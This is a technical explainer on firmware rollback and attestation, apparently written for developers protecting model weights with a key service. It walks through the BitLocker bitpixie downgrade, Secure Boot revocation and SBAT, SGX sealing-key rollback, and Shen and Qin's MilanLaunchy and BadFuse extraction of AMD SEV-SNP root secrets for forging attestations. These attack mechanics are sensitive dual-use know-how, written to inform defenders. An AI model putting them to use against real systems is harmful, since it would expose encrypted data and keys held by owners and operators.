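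BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, unlocks the disk without a password on many PCs. It does this using the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or part of the processor's firmware. As the computer starts, each piece of software measures the next and adds the result to a running hash in the TPM, much as the hardware does when it measures an enclave. The TPM keeps several of these hashes in numbered registers, and it decrypts the disk key only if certain registers hold the required values.

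The TPM is in effect a small key service, and the choice of registers is its key release policy. Neodyme's *On Secure Boot, TPMs, SBAT, and downgrades* compares two policies that Microsoft has used. The older one included register 4, which depends on the exact code of the boot loader, the program that starts Windows. Every change to the boot loader changed the register, and the user had to type in a 48-digit recovery key unless Windows had prepared for the change.

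The current default relies on register 7 instead. This register records whether Secure Boot is on and which certificate signed the boot loader. Secure Boot is the PC firmware feature that allows only approved software to start. Microsoft can now update the boot loader without changing the register, so users rarely see the recovery screen.

Microsoft had used the same 2011 certificate to sign every Windows boot loader, including old ones with the bitpixie flaw (CVE-2023-21563). A thief could make a stolen laptop start one of these old boot loaders. Secure Boot was on and the certificate was the expected one, so the TPM released the disk key, which the old boot loader failed to keep from the thief.

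Neodyme, a German security company, reported in January 2025 that the attack was still possible on up-to-date computers in BitLocker's default configuration. An attacker only had to plug in a network cable and a keyboard, without tampering with the hardware. Installing Windows updates didn't help, because the attacker supplied the flawed file.

The TPM enforced its policy correctly, but the policy required a boot loader from Microsoft without restricting its version. A key service that checks only who signed an enclave has the same weakness.

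In July 2024 Microsoft fixed the policy by adding register 4 back to the default and changing existing computers to match. An old boot loader could still start, but the TPM would no longer give it the disk key. Neodyme noticed the change when one of its staff could not reproduce a colleague's attack. A month after releasing the fix, Microsoft turned it off because incompatible firmware was sending some computers to the recovery screen.

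Microsoft has to predict measurements for millions of PCs with firmware from many manufacturers, and some of their updates change how the firmware takes measurements. A developer who runs a few hundred similar servers can test the new release on the same hardware first. An exact list of measurements is therefore much more practical for model weights than it was for BitLocker.

PC owners can also require a PIN before the TPM releases the key. Neodyme recommends this, since a thief with an old boot loader still wouldn't know the PIN. A PIN suits a laptop better than a server that has to restart unattended.

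### Why banning the old boot loaders takes years

Microsoft could also stop the old boot loaders from starting. Secure Boot has a list of allowed certificates and hashes, called db, and a list of forbidden ones, called dbx. The firmware won't run a boot program that matches an entry in dbx, even if its signature is valid.

The trouble is space. Most PCs reserve about 32 kilobytes for dbx, and Microsoft shares it with every other company whose boot software it signs. Each forbidden hash takes up 48 bytes, 32 for the hash itself and 16 to identify who added it. Even an empty list would therefore hold fewer than 700:

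32,768 bytes ÷ 48 bytes ≈ 682 hashes

In 2020, the response to BootHole, a single flaw in the Linux boot loader GRUB 2, added 150 hashes and three certificates to the Secure Boot revocation list, taking up about 10 kilobytes. The bitpixie flaw was in every Windows boot loader from the previous 15 years or so, and according to Neodyme, Microsoft would have had to list each of them separately.

BlackLotus, malware that loads before Windows, got past Secure Boot by bringing back old boot loaders that were not yet on dbx. *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (Ogbuanya, 2024) recounts that Microsoft responded in May 2023 with a policy that blocked vulnerable boot loaders by version number, and added the ones the policy missed to dbx. Microsoft then found several ways around this protection. In April 2024 it decided instead to block the 2011 certificate itself, which takes a single entry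 and covers every boot loader that Microsoft signed with it.

Forbidding the certificate also blocks harmless boot loaders, including the one on each PC that hasn't been updated. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) therefore sets out an order:

1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the allowed list.
2. Install a boot loader signed with the new certificate.
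3. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.
4. Store a minimum SVN for the boot loader in the firmware.

Windows enforces the order, because a computer that completed the third step first would not start. Recovery drives and installation disks with an old boot loader stop working after the third step, so the owner has to remake them beforehand. Ogbuanya warns that offices that start computers over a network can't switch the server to the new boot loader until every computer it serves accepts the new certificate, and that computers that have already forbidden the old certificate can't use the server until it switches.

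The change is also hard to undo, since even reformatting the disk doesn't remove the ban while Secure Boot stays on. Some firmware can't process the update, and Microsoft lists problems with certain HP, Qualcomm, Apple and VMware systems, among others. It advises companies to test one computer of each type before going further.

All this has delayed the ban. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Secure Boot Bug* (2023) reproduced a schedule under which Microsoft would turn the protection on by default in the first quarter of 2024. In August 2026 the company still hadn't announced a date. It has promised at least six months' notice, and if it keeps that promise, the compulsory phase can't begin before February 2027. Until that phase begins, a PC is protected only if its owner or administrator has opted in.

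### From hashes to version numbers

The fourth step is meant to prevent a repeat. When the new Windows boot loader starts, it compares its own SVN with the minimum stored in the firmware and stops if its own is lower. When Microsoft fixes a serious flaw, it raises both numbers in the same monthly update, and every older boot loader with the check stops working on computers that have stored the new minimum. This replaces a growing list of hashes with one small integer, but recovery drives still need remaking each time the minimum rises.

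The old boot loader performs this check on itself, so the method works only for releases that already contain the check. Boot loaders from before 2024 don't check the stored number and would start regardless, so Microsoft also needs to ban the 2011 certificate. A key service doesn't have this limitation because it compares the SVN in the attestation with its own minimum, without relying on the old enclave's code.

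Linux moved to version numbers earlier, with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Most Linux distributions start with a small program called a shim, which Microsoft signs. The shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the next program, usually GRUB 2, so the distribution can update GRUB without asking Microsoft for a new signature.

Under SBAT, each program carries its name and a generation number, which its developers raise when they fix a security flaw. The program's signature also covers the number, so an attacker can't alter the number without invalidating the signature. The shim has a built-in list of minimum generations and also reads any newer list stored in the firmware. It checks itself, then everything it loads.

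A program can have more than one generation number. One version of Debian's shim required at least generation 3 for GRUB and generation 4 for Debian's own build of it. If a flaw exists only in Debian's changes, Debian's developers can raise the Debian number without blocking other distributions' builds of GRUB.

SBAT has caused lockouts too. In August 2024 a Windows update raised the minimums to block vulnerable copies of GRUB, and Linux no longer started on some computers that had both systems installed. The error message reported a security policy violation but didn't identify Windows as the cause.

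Linux developers also disagree about how far to extend the scheme. Some want the firmware to start the Linux kernel directly, which would mean giving the kernel a generation number as well. Kernel developers often regard only the newest version of each branch as secure, and distributions copy fixes into older versions in different orders, so two kernels with the same number could have different flaws. Neodyme adds that somebody would have to decide which bugs are serious enough to justify raising the number, as enclave developers do with SVNs.

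### Old boot loaders that ignore the new rules

In July 2026 the Slovak security company ESET (2026) announced that it had found 11 old shims, all signed by Microsoft, that could bypass Secure Boot. They came from Linux distributions, PC diagnostic tools and other software. Any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot programs would accept a copy from an attacker, even if none of this software was installed on it. Most PCs trusted that certificate, whichever operating system they ran.

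According to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, several vendors had made their own versions of an early shim and didn't update them when the original project fixed the shim's flaws. Nobody had put the old versions on dbx, so fully patched computers continued to trust them.

The shims also trusted other old programs. ESET found that some accepted fewer than ten and others close to a hundred, with dates between 2013 and 2025. One shim, from Oracle Linux, accepted a copy of GRUB with a flaw that had been public since 2015.

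SBAT could not block any of this because shim did not support it until version 15.3, and all 11 shims were version 0.9 or older. Shims that old do not read SBAT's list of minimum generations, so they will load a copy of GRUB that a current shim would reject.

Shims older than version 0.9 also lack another safeguard. Companies can add their own certificates to a shim's allowed list and withdraw them through a separate forbidden list, but these older shims read the allowed list and ignore the forbidden one. ESET's example is a version 0.8 shim that Microsoft signed for the Finnish board that runs school-leaving examinations. This shim would still accept a certificate that a company had withdrawn.

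Microsoft had to go back to hashes to block the shims. ESET reported them to CERT/CC on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft added the 11 hashes to dbx on 9 June, three weeks later than first planned. The entries take up only about half a kilobyte. Hashes are still practical when there are few bad releases and they have been identified.

The 2011 certificate for other companies' software expired on 27 June 2026. Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature, so everything signed with the certificate stays trusted unless dbx blocks it.

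ESET's larger concern is that nobody knows how many old shims remain. Since 2017, volunteers have reviewed new shims in a public repository before Microsoft signs them, but there is no complete record of the shims it signed earlier. An enclave developer can avoid this gap by recording the measurement and SVN of every release it signs, including test builds and versions made for a single customer. If the key service has also enforced a minimum SVN since the first release, the rule covers every release.

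## Intel SGX: keys that depend on the enclave's version

A key service can apply a minimum SVN only to enclaves that contact it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which shield part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, also let an enclave use a key that the processor derives without any service. The enclave uses this key to seal data on the host's disk. Some sealing rules for Windows enclaves let an old release read a repaired release's data. Intel tried to prevent this in SGX by making the SVN one of the inputs to the key.

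The idea of tying keys to an enclave's version dates from before SGX went on sale. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that ships without secrets. After installation, its enclave attests to a service provider, receives the secrets and seals them for later use. Intel's engineers wanted an updated enclave to read data sealed by the older version, but they didn't want the older version to read the update's data, because the update might fix a security flaw.

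### What goes into a sealing key

Before shipping an enclave, the developer signs a certificate for it. The certificate contains the expected measurement, the developer's public key, a 16-bit product number and a 16-bit SVN. When a host starts the enclave, the processor checks the signature, compares the measurement with what the host loaded, and records a hash of the public key as the signer's identity. As in SBAT, the signature covers the SVN, so an attacker can't raise it in an old release. Re-signing the release with another key produces a valid certificate but changes the signer's identity and therefore the sealing keys.

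The enclave requests a sealing key with an instruction called EGETKEY. Lebbink (2018), in *EGETKEY*, reproduces Intel's pseudocode for it. For a key based on the signer, and without some minor inputs, the processor computes

*K* = F(*P*, signer, product number, *s*, *c*, *o*, *d*, *r*)

Here F is the key derivation function and *P* is a secret unique to the processor. The enclave requests a particular enclave SVN, *s*, and processor SVN, *c*. The machine's owner can set *o*, *d* records whether debugging is on, and *r* is a number that the enclave supplies. The processor takes the signer and the product number from its own record of the running enclave, so an enclave can't request another developer's key. It can choose *s*, on one condition:

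*s* ≤ *v*

where *v* is the running enclave's own SVN. If *s* is higher, the instruction returns an error and no key.

The secret *P* ties sealed data to one machine. According to the survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), it comes from a root sealing key that the manufacturer puts into the processor's fuses. Intel's *Video Series* explains that a second computer can't unseal a copied file even if it runs exactly the same program. This is awkward in a cloud, where operators move virtual machines between physical machines (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, 2018). The debugging input stops an attacker from opening sealed files by running the same enclave under a debugger.

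The processor SVN is a 128-bit value that reflects the versions of the microcode and other firmware modules. Intel's manual warns that it isn't an integer, so software can't tell which of two values is newer by comparing them as numbers. An enclave can request the key for an earlier processor SVN only if no component is older now than it was then. If an attacker starts the machine with old microcode, even a current enclave can't obtain the keys that belong to the newer microcode.

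The rule doesn't distinguish between programs that have the same signer and product number. If a developer signs an internal test tool with the product number of its weight-loading enclave and gives the tool a high SVN, the tool can obtain the keys to the enclave's sealed files. Each product therefore needs its own product number.

### An upgrade from release 6 to release 7

Suppose release 6 of an enclave has SVN 6 and leaks memory. Release 7 fixes the leak and has SVN 7. A file that release 6 sealed is still on the machine.

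1. The host starts release 7, which reads a label on the file and learns that its key belongs to SVN 6. Sample code from Fortanix, a company that makes tools for SGX, stores the enclave SVN and the processor SVN next to the sealed data for this purpose. The label isn't secret, and altering it only makes the enclave derive the wrong key.
2. Release 7 requests the key for SVN 6. Because 6 ≤ 7, the processor supplies it, and the enclave decrypts the data.
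3. Release 7 requests the key for SVN 7, encrypts the data with it and writes a new file.
4. Somebody starts release 6 and gives it the new file. Release 6 needs the key for SVN 7, but 7 > 6, so the processor returns an error.

The protection depends on release 7 resealing the data at SVN 7, because an enclave may also seal at a lower SVN than its own. A developer who wants to be able to return to release 6 could have release 7 seal at SVN 6 for a while, but the leak in release 6 could also expose the new data. A patched build of release 6 with SVN 7 is a safer fallback.

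Resealing doesn't change the old file. The host may have copied it before the upgrade, and release 6 can still request the key for SVN 6 on that machine years later. EGETKEY compares the requested SVN only with the enclave's own SVN, so the developer can't raise a separate minimum after finding a flaw. The rule therefore protects secrets that first reach the machine after the upgrade, but a flaw in release 6 can still expose any secret that release 6 sealed.

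An intruder who exploits release 6 can also forge data, because the key for SVN 6 lets them write a file that release 7 will accept as coming from release 6. The developer can have release 8 reject anything sealed below SVN 7, although a machine that skipped release 7 would then lose its data.

### When the enclave keeps the weight key on local disk

Suppose this enclave serves a model. When it first starts, release 6 gets the data key from the key service and seals it on the machine's disk so that the enclave can restart during a network failure. Anati and colleagues expected many programs to work this way, attesting only rarely, for example when they enrol. Sealing the key would also suit a developer who follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion to keep the key service offline most of the time.

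The developer finds the leak, ships release 7 and removes release 6 from the key release policy. Release 7 reseals the data key at SVN 7. But an intruder who controls the host has kept the old file, which was sealed at SVN 6. They start release 6, which gets the sealing key for SVN 6 from the processor and opens the file. The data key is now in the memory of a program that leaks memory. The key service never received a request, so it could not refuse or log one.

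Resealing didn't help because both files contain the same data key. The intruder has to work on the machine that made the old file, because a copy of its disk isn't enough. But if several hundred machines in a fleet share a data key, the intruder needs only one that cached the key under release 6.

The developer has a few ways to respond, most of them weak:

- It can order every machine to delete the old file, but it can't check whether a hostile host kept a copy.
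- It can put an expiry date inside the sealed file. Release 6 would have to learn the date from somewhere, and if it asks the host, the host can lie.
- It can change the owner's value, *o*, which changes every sealing key on the machine. Intel designed this for people who sell or lend a computer, and deliberately made it reversible: restoring the old value restores access to the old files. It helps only if the intruder can't change that setting. On a customer's server, the customer controls it.
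- It can re-encrypt the weights, if the intruder hasn't copied them yet.

The reliable approach is to request the data key from the key service at every start instead of caching it. Removing a release from the policy then works as intended, but the key service must be available at every restart.

Another approach is to stop old releases from running at all. In Keyfort, a design for small RISC-V devices, Wilde and colleagues require the trusted software beneath the enclaves to keep a rollback-protected record of each program's latest version. SGX sealing has no such record.

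Kisand and Randmets (2025) note in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* that Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's newer technology for whole virtual machines, doesn't offer sealing. A developer who serves a model from a TDX machine therefore can't cache the data key under a processor-derived sealing key, but could recreate the problem with some other form of local storage.

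### Sealing to a measurement or to a signer

EGETKEY can also base the key on the enclave's exact measurement. Only an identical enclave on the same processor can then obtain it.

| | Sealed to a measurement | Sealed to a signer and SVN |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new release open the old release's files? | No | Yes |
| Can the old release open the new release's files? | No | Only if the new release sealed them at the old SVN or lower |
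| Can the old release open its own old files? | Yes | Yes |
| Who can authorise a successor? | Nobody, unless the old release contains code for handing over its data | Whoever holds the signing key |

Neither choice solves the problem of the cached weight key, because release 6 can open its own old files either way. Anati and colleagues recommend sealing to a measurement for data that nobody should use after a vulnerability appears, such as a login credential that the provider can cancel and replace, but a data key for weights is harder to replace.

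Sealing to a signer makes upgrades easy, but the holder of the signing key can read all the sealed data. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data inside SGX enclaves, accepted this risk for years. Its nodes share a secret called the consensus seed, from which they derive the network's encryption keys. Each node seals the seed on its own disk so that it can restart, much as an enclave does with a cached weight key.

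SCRT Labs, which develops the network, chose signer sealing in 2020 because the alternative would have delayed the launch by at least six months, according to its *Request for Feedback* (2023). The company acknowledged that this let it decrypt the network's entire state at will, but said it had never done so. To do this, it would only have had to sign an enclave that revealed the seed and run it on one node. No SVN rule can prevent this, because the signer chooses the SVN.

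In 2025 the network began moving to measurement sealing. SCRT Labs' *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing* describes the handover. The old enclave passes on the seed only if the network's validators, the operators who confirm its transactions, have approved the new enclave's measurement. SCRT Labs also had to sign the new enclave until it removed that requirement in version 1.24.0.

This protection makes a faulty release more dangerous. If the new enclave fails to start properly, a repaired build can't open the seed because its measurement is different. Secret Network therefore added an emergency procedure in which the old enclave exports the seed again, this time to the repaired build. Validators with 66% of the voting power, or 11 out of a list of 25, must sign the new measurement. The procedure works only because the old enclave can still open its own copy of the seed. A weight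 developer who relied on such a procedure would have to let the old release keep access to the data key, even if the upgrade was meant to fix a flaw in that release.

The policy change also couldn't affect copies of the seed that nodes had already sealed to the signer. Secret Network's *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21* introduced a new seed for new data, but the network did not re-encrypt its history, so the old seed still decrypts the older records.

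powHSM, software that guards signing keys for a bridge between Bitcoin and another blockchain, started with measurement sealing and no way to upgrade. Up to version 5.4, every new release meant creating new keys and changing the bridge's membership, which took a lot of time. Its developers then added a transfer between enclaves. A required number of keyholders sign a message that names both the old and the new measurement, the two enclaves attest to each other on the same machine, and the old one sends its data over an encrypted channel. The developers didn't want to seal to a signer because a signing key is hard to protect and gives too much power to whoever holds it.

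A developer with a key service doesn't need such a transfer for a weight key, because release 7 can request the data key from the service. The missing upgrade path therefore matters little, and measurement sealing is the better choice if the developer insists on a local cache. It prevents someone with a stolen signing key from opening the cached file with their own enclave, although release 6 can still open it.

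### Microcode updates and Gramine's sealed files

A change to the processor's microcode can also make sealed files unreadable, even if the enclave stays the same, because the sealing key depends on the processor's SVN. Intel's development kit handles this automatically. According to an Intel moderator on the company's forum, the sealed file contains everything the kit needs to unseal it after a firmware update.

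Gramine, an open-source system that runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX enclaves, needs a separate step to migrate sealed files when the processor SVN changes. In October 2025, a contributor proposed an option that records the current processor SVN in a small file beside the sealed ones (njeans, 2025, *Allow for tcb migration of sealed files*). If the SVN has changed at the next start, the enclave decrypts the files with the key for the old SVN and encrypts them again with the key for the new one. The option covers only files sealed to a measurement. njeans left out signer-sealed files because a developer can apparently migrate those by signing a new enclave.

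Re-encrypting a cached 32-byte key takes no noticeable time. For a terabyte of stored model weights, re-encryption takes about 17 minutes, and the enclave can't serve the model until it finishes.

The option is off by default, and the proposed Gramine documentation warns that it lets an enclave accept files made under old, possibly vulnerable microcode. The application's developer is responsible for verifying those files. This is difficult because an enclave can't detect when the host has replaced a closed file with an older copy (Gramine, 2024). The record of the old SVN is in the same directory as the files, so the host can restore old copies of both, and the enclave would then reseal the old data under the current SVN. An attacker who had extracted the old sealing key through a microcode flaw could get forged files resealed in the same way.

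In June 2026 the proposal was still open. A developer who caches only a weight key can do without the proposed change by discarding the key after each microcode update and requesting it again. The enclave must then send a new attestation, so the key service can check both the release and the new firmware before responding. However, an intruder who kept the old sealed file can still open it by starting the machine with the old microcode and running the old release.

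## AMD SEV-SNP: a signing key tied to the firmware version, and how it was broken

A key service learns a machine's firmware versions from an attestation that the firmware itself produces. An attacker who controls an old, flawed release can therefore make it report a newer version number. AMD's first server chips for confidential computing had no defence against this. Their successors give each firmware version its own signing key, so an old release can't sign as a newer one. In 2026 two researchers took control of old firmware on one of these later chips. They couldn't sign as newer firmware until they used another flaw to extract the secret from which all the chip's signing keys are derived.

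### One signing key for life

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), presented in 2016, encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. The secure processor, a small Arm processor on the same chip as the main processor, manages the encryption keys and handles attestation. It starts before the main processor and loads its firmware from flash memory on the motherboard.

Each chip has a 32-byte secret in its fuses, which can be set once and never reset. In the first SEV chips, the firmware derived an endorsement key from this secret alone and used the key to prove that the machine was genuine. The key therefore stayed the same for the life of the chip.

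Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found a flaw in how the secure processor checked its firmware's signature, which let them load their own firmware. AMD had already fixed the flaw in newer releases, but the chip accepted any release AMD had signed, so the researchers could reinstall a flawed one on an updated machine. They extracted the endorsement keys of three first-generation EPYC server processors and, as proof, used them to sign the paper's title.

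SEV customers could start a virtual machine with an encrypted disk and send the disk key only after checking the attestation. A developer would protect encrypted model weights the same way. An attacker with a stolen endorsement key could complete this exchange on a computer without memory encryption and read the disk key.

The stolen key could come from a different machine than the one under attack. A dishonest administrator could ask a fully patched host to move a running virtual machine to another server, and use the stolen key to pose as that server. The patched host would then encrypt the virtual machine's memory in a form the administrator could decrypt.

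New firmware couldn't repair this because it derived the same endorsement key as the old firmware. AMD could have made the chips reject old releases by switching to a different firmware-signing key, but Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even after a switch, the stolen endorsement keys would have remained valid. Customers could demand a minimum version of SEV's interface, but the firmware itself enforced the minimum, so an attacker's firmware could report any version.

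Buhren and colleagues proposed including the versions in the derivation:

*S*₁ = KDF(*v*₁, *R*)

*S*₂ = KDF(*v*₂, *S*₁)

Here *R* is the secret in the fuses, *v*₁ is the version of the secure processor's operating system, *v*₂ is the version of the SEV firmware, and KDF is a key derivation function. The endorsement key would be derived from *S*₂. Only the permanent code inside the chip would have access to *R*. Every combination of versions would have its own key and certificate, and AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws.

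### A chain of hashes

AMD adopted a key of this kind, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), in SEV-SNP, which first appeared in its third-generation EPYC chips, code-named Milan. The chip derives the VCEK by hashing a secret repeatedly, with fewer hashes for higher SVNs.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out the calculation. SVNs run from 0 to 255, and the chain starts at the top with the root secret:

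*T*₂₅₅ = *R*

*T*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*T*ᵢ)

Firmware with SVN *s* gets a key based on *T*ₛ, which is 255 − *s* hashes away from the root. Suppose one release of the boot loader, the first firmware that the secure processor loads, has SVN 3 and the next has SVN 4:

- For SVN 4, the chip hashes the root secret 255 − 4 = 251 times to get *T*₄.
- For SVN 3, it hashes the root secret 255 − 3 = 252 times to get *T*₃.

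*T*₃ is therefore H(*T*₄), so anyone who has *T*₄ can compute *T*₃ with one hash. Going from *T*₃ to *T*₄ would mean finding the input that produced a known hash, which nobody can do in practice with a sound hash function. An attacker who controls every instruction of the SVN 3 boot loader still cannot compute the SVN 4 key.

The chip repeats this for each layer of firmware. In Shen and Qin's description of Milan, the lowest layer is the BootROM, permanent code inside the chip, and it has no SVN. The three layers above it are the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode, and each has an SVN. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) also lists an SVN for the secure processor's operating system, and a fifth for the newer Turin chips.

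The BootROM hashes the root secret down to *T*ₛ for the boot loader's SVN. It then applies one last hash with a string of zeros in front of the input:

*S* = H(zeros ‖ *T*ₛ)

The boot loader receives *S* and uses it as the top of a new chain for the next layer. The zeros ensure that *S* isn't a value on the first chain. Before handing over control, the BootROM blocks access to the root secret and erases the values for SVNs above the boot loader's own.

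Because of this layering, an attacker who controls a boot loader with SVN 3 has the top of the next chain and can compute keys for any SVN of the layers above. They can claim the newest SEV firmware and microcode, but not a boot loader SVN above 3. A verifier that checks only the SEV firmware's SVN would miss the attack.

To check an attestation, a verifier needs a certificate from AMD for that chip and that exact combination of SVNs. AMD generates each certificate on request and writes the SVNs into it, according to its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). If the SVN 3 boot loader reports SVN 4, the signature doesn't match the certificate for SVN 4. If it reports SVN 3, the signature is valid, but a policy that requires at least SVN 4 rejects the attestation.

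Milan lets an old boot loader start. The VCEK only prevents it from passing as a newer one, so somebody still has to keep the policy's minimums up to date. In November 2023, AMD (2023) listed minimums for Milan of 9 for the SEV-SNP firmware, 3 for the boot loader, and either 169 or 47 for the microcode, depending on the chip revision. By February 2025 the value for the SEV-SNP firmware had reached 24, after Google researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode. A policy that still had the 2023 numbers would have accepted machines with that flaw.

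### Why newer firmware can still use the older keys

According to AMD's specification, firmware can compute the VCEK for any version up to its own so that secrets can move from one version to the next. A virtual machine can request a key derived from the VCEK and use it to encrypt files. After a firmware update, it needs the old key to decrypt them, much as a new SGX enclave can request the sealing key for an earlier SVN. The design Buhren and colleagues proposed doesn't allow this, because the key for one version can't be computed from the key for another.

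Signing with an older key also makes updates smoother. A new SVN means a new VCEK and certificate, and attestation fails if the verifier doesn't have the certificate yet. To avoid this, a host can install new firmware and keep signing with the previous key for a while. AMD also lets customers download certificates for SVNs it hasn't released yet.

An attestation consequently contains several sets of SVNs:

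- The current SVNs belong to the firmware that is running now.
- The committed SVNs are the limit for rollbacks. A host can try out new firmware without stopping its virtual machines and go back to the previous version, until it commits to the new one.
- The reported SVNs are the ones that went into the signing key.
- The launch SVNs are those that were current when the virtual machine started.

Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of AMD slides for Linux developers, gives the order that genuine firmware maintains:

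reported ≤ committed ≤ current

Powell suggests judging a machine by its committed SVNs, because the host may be about to roll back the current firmware. Checking only the committed SVNs is unsafe, however, because only the reported SVNs affect the signing key. An attacker who controls a boot loader with SVN 3 can produce an attestation with a reported SVN of 3 and a false committed SVN of 4, and sign it with the genuine key for SVN 3.

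A key service should therefore apply its minimums to the reported SVNs. If the machine's firmware is genuine, the committed SVNs will then meet those minimums too. However, the service will refuse a host that has installed a fix but still signs with the older key, so the operator has to switch keys before the developer raises the minimum.

The launch SVNs matter because a host can update the firmware while a virtual machine is running. If the machine started on flawed firmware, an attacker may have tampered with the machine before the update. For something as valuable as a weight key, a developer can apply the same minimums to the launch SVNs and restart every virtual machine after a firmware fix.

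SEV-SNP also has a field for the SVN of the developer's own software. The developer signs a small block of data containing the release's expected measurement and identifying details, and the firmware refuses to start the virtual machine if its measurement does not match. The attestation then includes the SVN and a hash of the developer's public key. A key release policy can require both, which the AWS policy for Nitro enclaves could not do. The block is optional, so the policy must reject attestations without the right key hash.

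### How Shen and Qin reached the root secret

The protection depends on keeping *R* secret. In 2021 Buhren and another group of researchers obtained an equivalent secret by disturbing the chip's power supply during startup. This made the chip skip the signature check and load their firmware, which they had given the highest SVN, 255. The number of hashes for that SVN is 255 − 255 = 0, so knowing its secret is as good as knowing the root. According to Shen and Qin, the method worked on the first three generations of AMD's Zen processors. The attacker generally has to open the server's case, and AMD doesn't promise protection against physical attacks.

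Shen and Qin achieved the same result with software alone. They used Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors on a Tyan server motherboard running Ubuntu 22.04. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host and can rewrite the flash memory that holds the firmware, for example through the server's remote management controller. These assumptions fit SEV-SNP's threat model, which treats the host's software and BIOS as hostile.

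The attack first requires running the attacker's own code on the secure processor, using a method called MilanLaunchy. This method exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in November 2021 without technical details. AMD encrypted some of Milan's firmware and signed the encrypted bytes, so an attacker could change the code the chip ran by changing the decryption key, without invalidating the signature. A separate check was supposed to protect the decryption key, but it relied on a secret that is the same in every Milan chip. Zen 1 chips don't have this flaw because the signature covers the decrypted firmware. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware.

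In response, AMD stopped encrypting the firmware in 2021 and raised the boot loader's SVN. It couldn't fix the BootROM, which nobody can change after manufacture, so old encrypted releases still start on every Milan chip. Shen and Qin could run their code, but the chip gave it only the secret for the lowest boot loader SVN. A verifier that required any reasonable minimum SVN would have rejected their attestations. In 2019, by contrast, each chip had only one endorsement key, and an attacker who controlled old firmware could extract it.

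Shen and Qin then looked at how the chip protects the root secret. After the BootROM reads it, the hardware blocks further reads until the power is turned off and on again. The block worked in their tests, but it didn't apply to writes. The boot loader contains a function for setting fuses, which lets server makers tie a chip to their own BIOS. Shen and Qin discovered that the same function could change the fuses that hold the chip's secrets. They called the attack BadFuse and found two ways to carry it out.

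One way uses an undocumented option that replaces AMD's firmware-signing key. With it, Shen and Qin could make the chip trust their own key and then sign firmware with SVN 255. As in the 2021 attack, this gave them the equivalent of the root secret.

The other way is to alter the fuses that hold the root secret. Changing the secret also changes the signing key, so an attacker who can't read the fuses can still infer their contents from the effect of each write. The chip can use error-correcting codes and a checksum to detect an altered secret, but neither was switched on.

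An attacker who has the root secret can compute the signing key for every SVN of every layer and forge attestations for any firmware version, including unreleased ones.

### What this means for a key service

An attacker with a Milan chip's root secret can forge an attestation without running any enclave. They can include the measurement of the newest approved release, the newest SVNs and their own public key. The attestation passes the key service's checks, so the service encrypts the data key for the attacker. Raising the minimum SVN doesn't help, because the attacker can also compute the signing key for the new minimum.

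If the policy accepts any genuine Milan chip, the attacker can use one bought second-hand. Each AMD certificate identifies the chip it belongs to, so a developer can restrict the policy to the chips in its own servers. The attacker then has to extract the secret from one of those. This is an obstacle for an outsider but not for someone who already controls one of the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the second kind of attacker in their design.

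The stricter choice is to stop releasing keys to Milan machines. AMD uses a different root certificate for Milan than for its later chips, so a verifier can do this by removing the Milan certificate from its trusted list. The developer would then have to replace any Milan servers that run the model.

AMD can't easily withdraw the certificates of a single compromised chip. It publishes a revocation list, but such lists identify certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. AMD could refuse to issue more certificates for that chip, but those it has already issued are valid for seven years.

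Some cloud providers sign attestations with a key that AMD issues to them, in place of the VCEK. AMD sends this key to each machine encrypted under a secret unique to the chip. Shen and Qin conclude that its security depends on the same foundation as the VCEK's. Using this key might stop an attacker who has only a second-hand chip, but not necessarily one who controls a Milan host at the provider.

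### AMD's reply and the proposed remedies

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 24 February and then until 12 May, because it also affected some Threadripper workstation processors. The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". It reasoned that BadFuse requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

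AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it isn't possible on version 1.0.0.3 or later of the Milan firmware package. That is true while a machine runs such firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a host that chooses the firmware, and Milan processors still boot the older releases. The 2021 fix protected users by keeping the old boot loader's keys separate from those of newer versions, but BadFuse removes that separation, which AMD's reply doesn't address.

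To counter the replacement of AMD's signing key, Shen and Qin suggest removing the option from the chip, or including the signing key in the derivation so that firmware signed with another key gets different secrets. To counter direct changes to the root secret, they suggest write-protecting its fuses or making the error-correcting codes and checksum compulsory. The codes would limit how many bits an attacker could change without being detected. Most of these changes affect the BootROM or the fuse hardware, so they would help future chips rather than the Milan servers now in use.

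A more thorough change would include a hash of the firmware itself in the key derivation, as the DICE industry standard does. Malicious firmware would then get the wrong keys whatever SVN it supplied. But newer firmware could no longer derive older keys, so stored secrets would have to be carried across each update some other way. AMD also couldn't ship several releases under one SVN, because each would have a different key. SGX developers face much the same choice when they decide whether to seal data to a measurement or to a signer.

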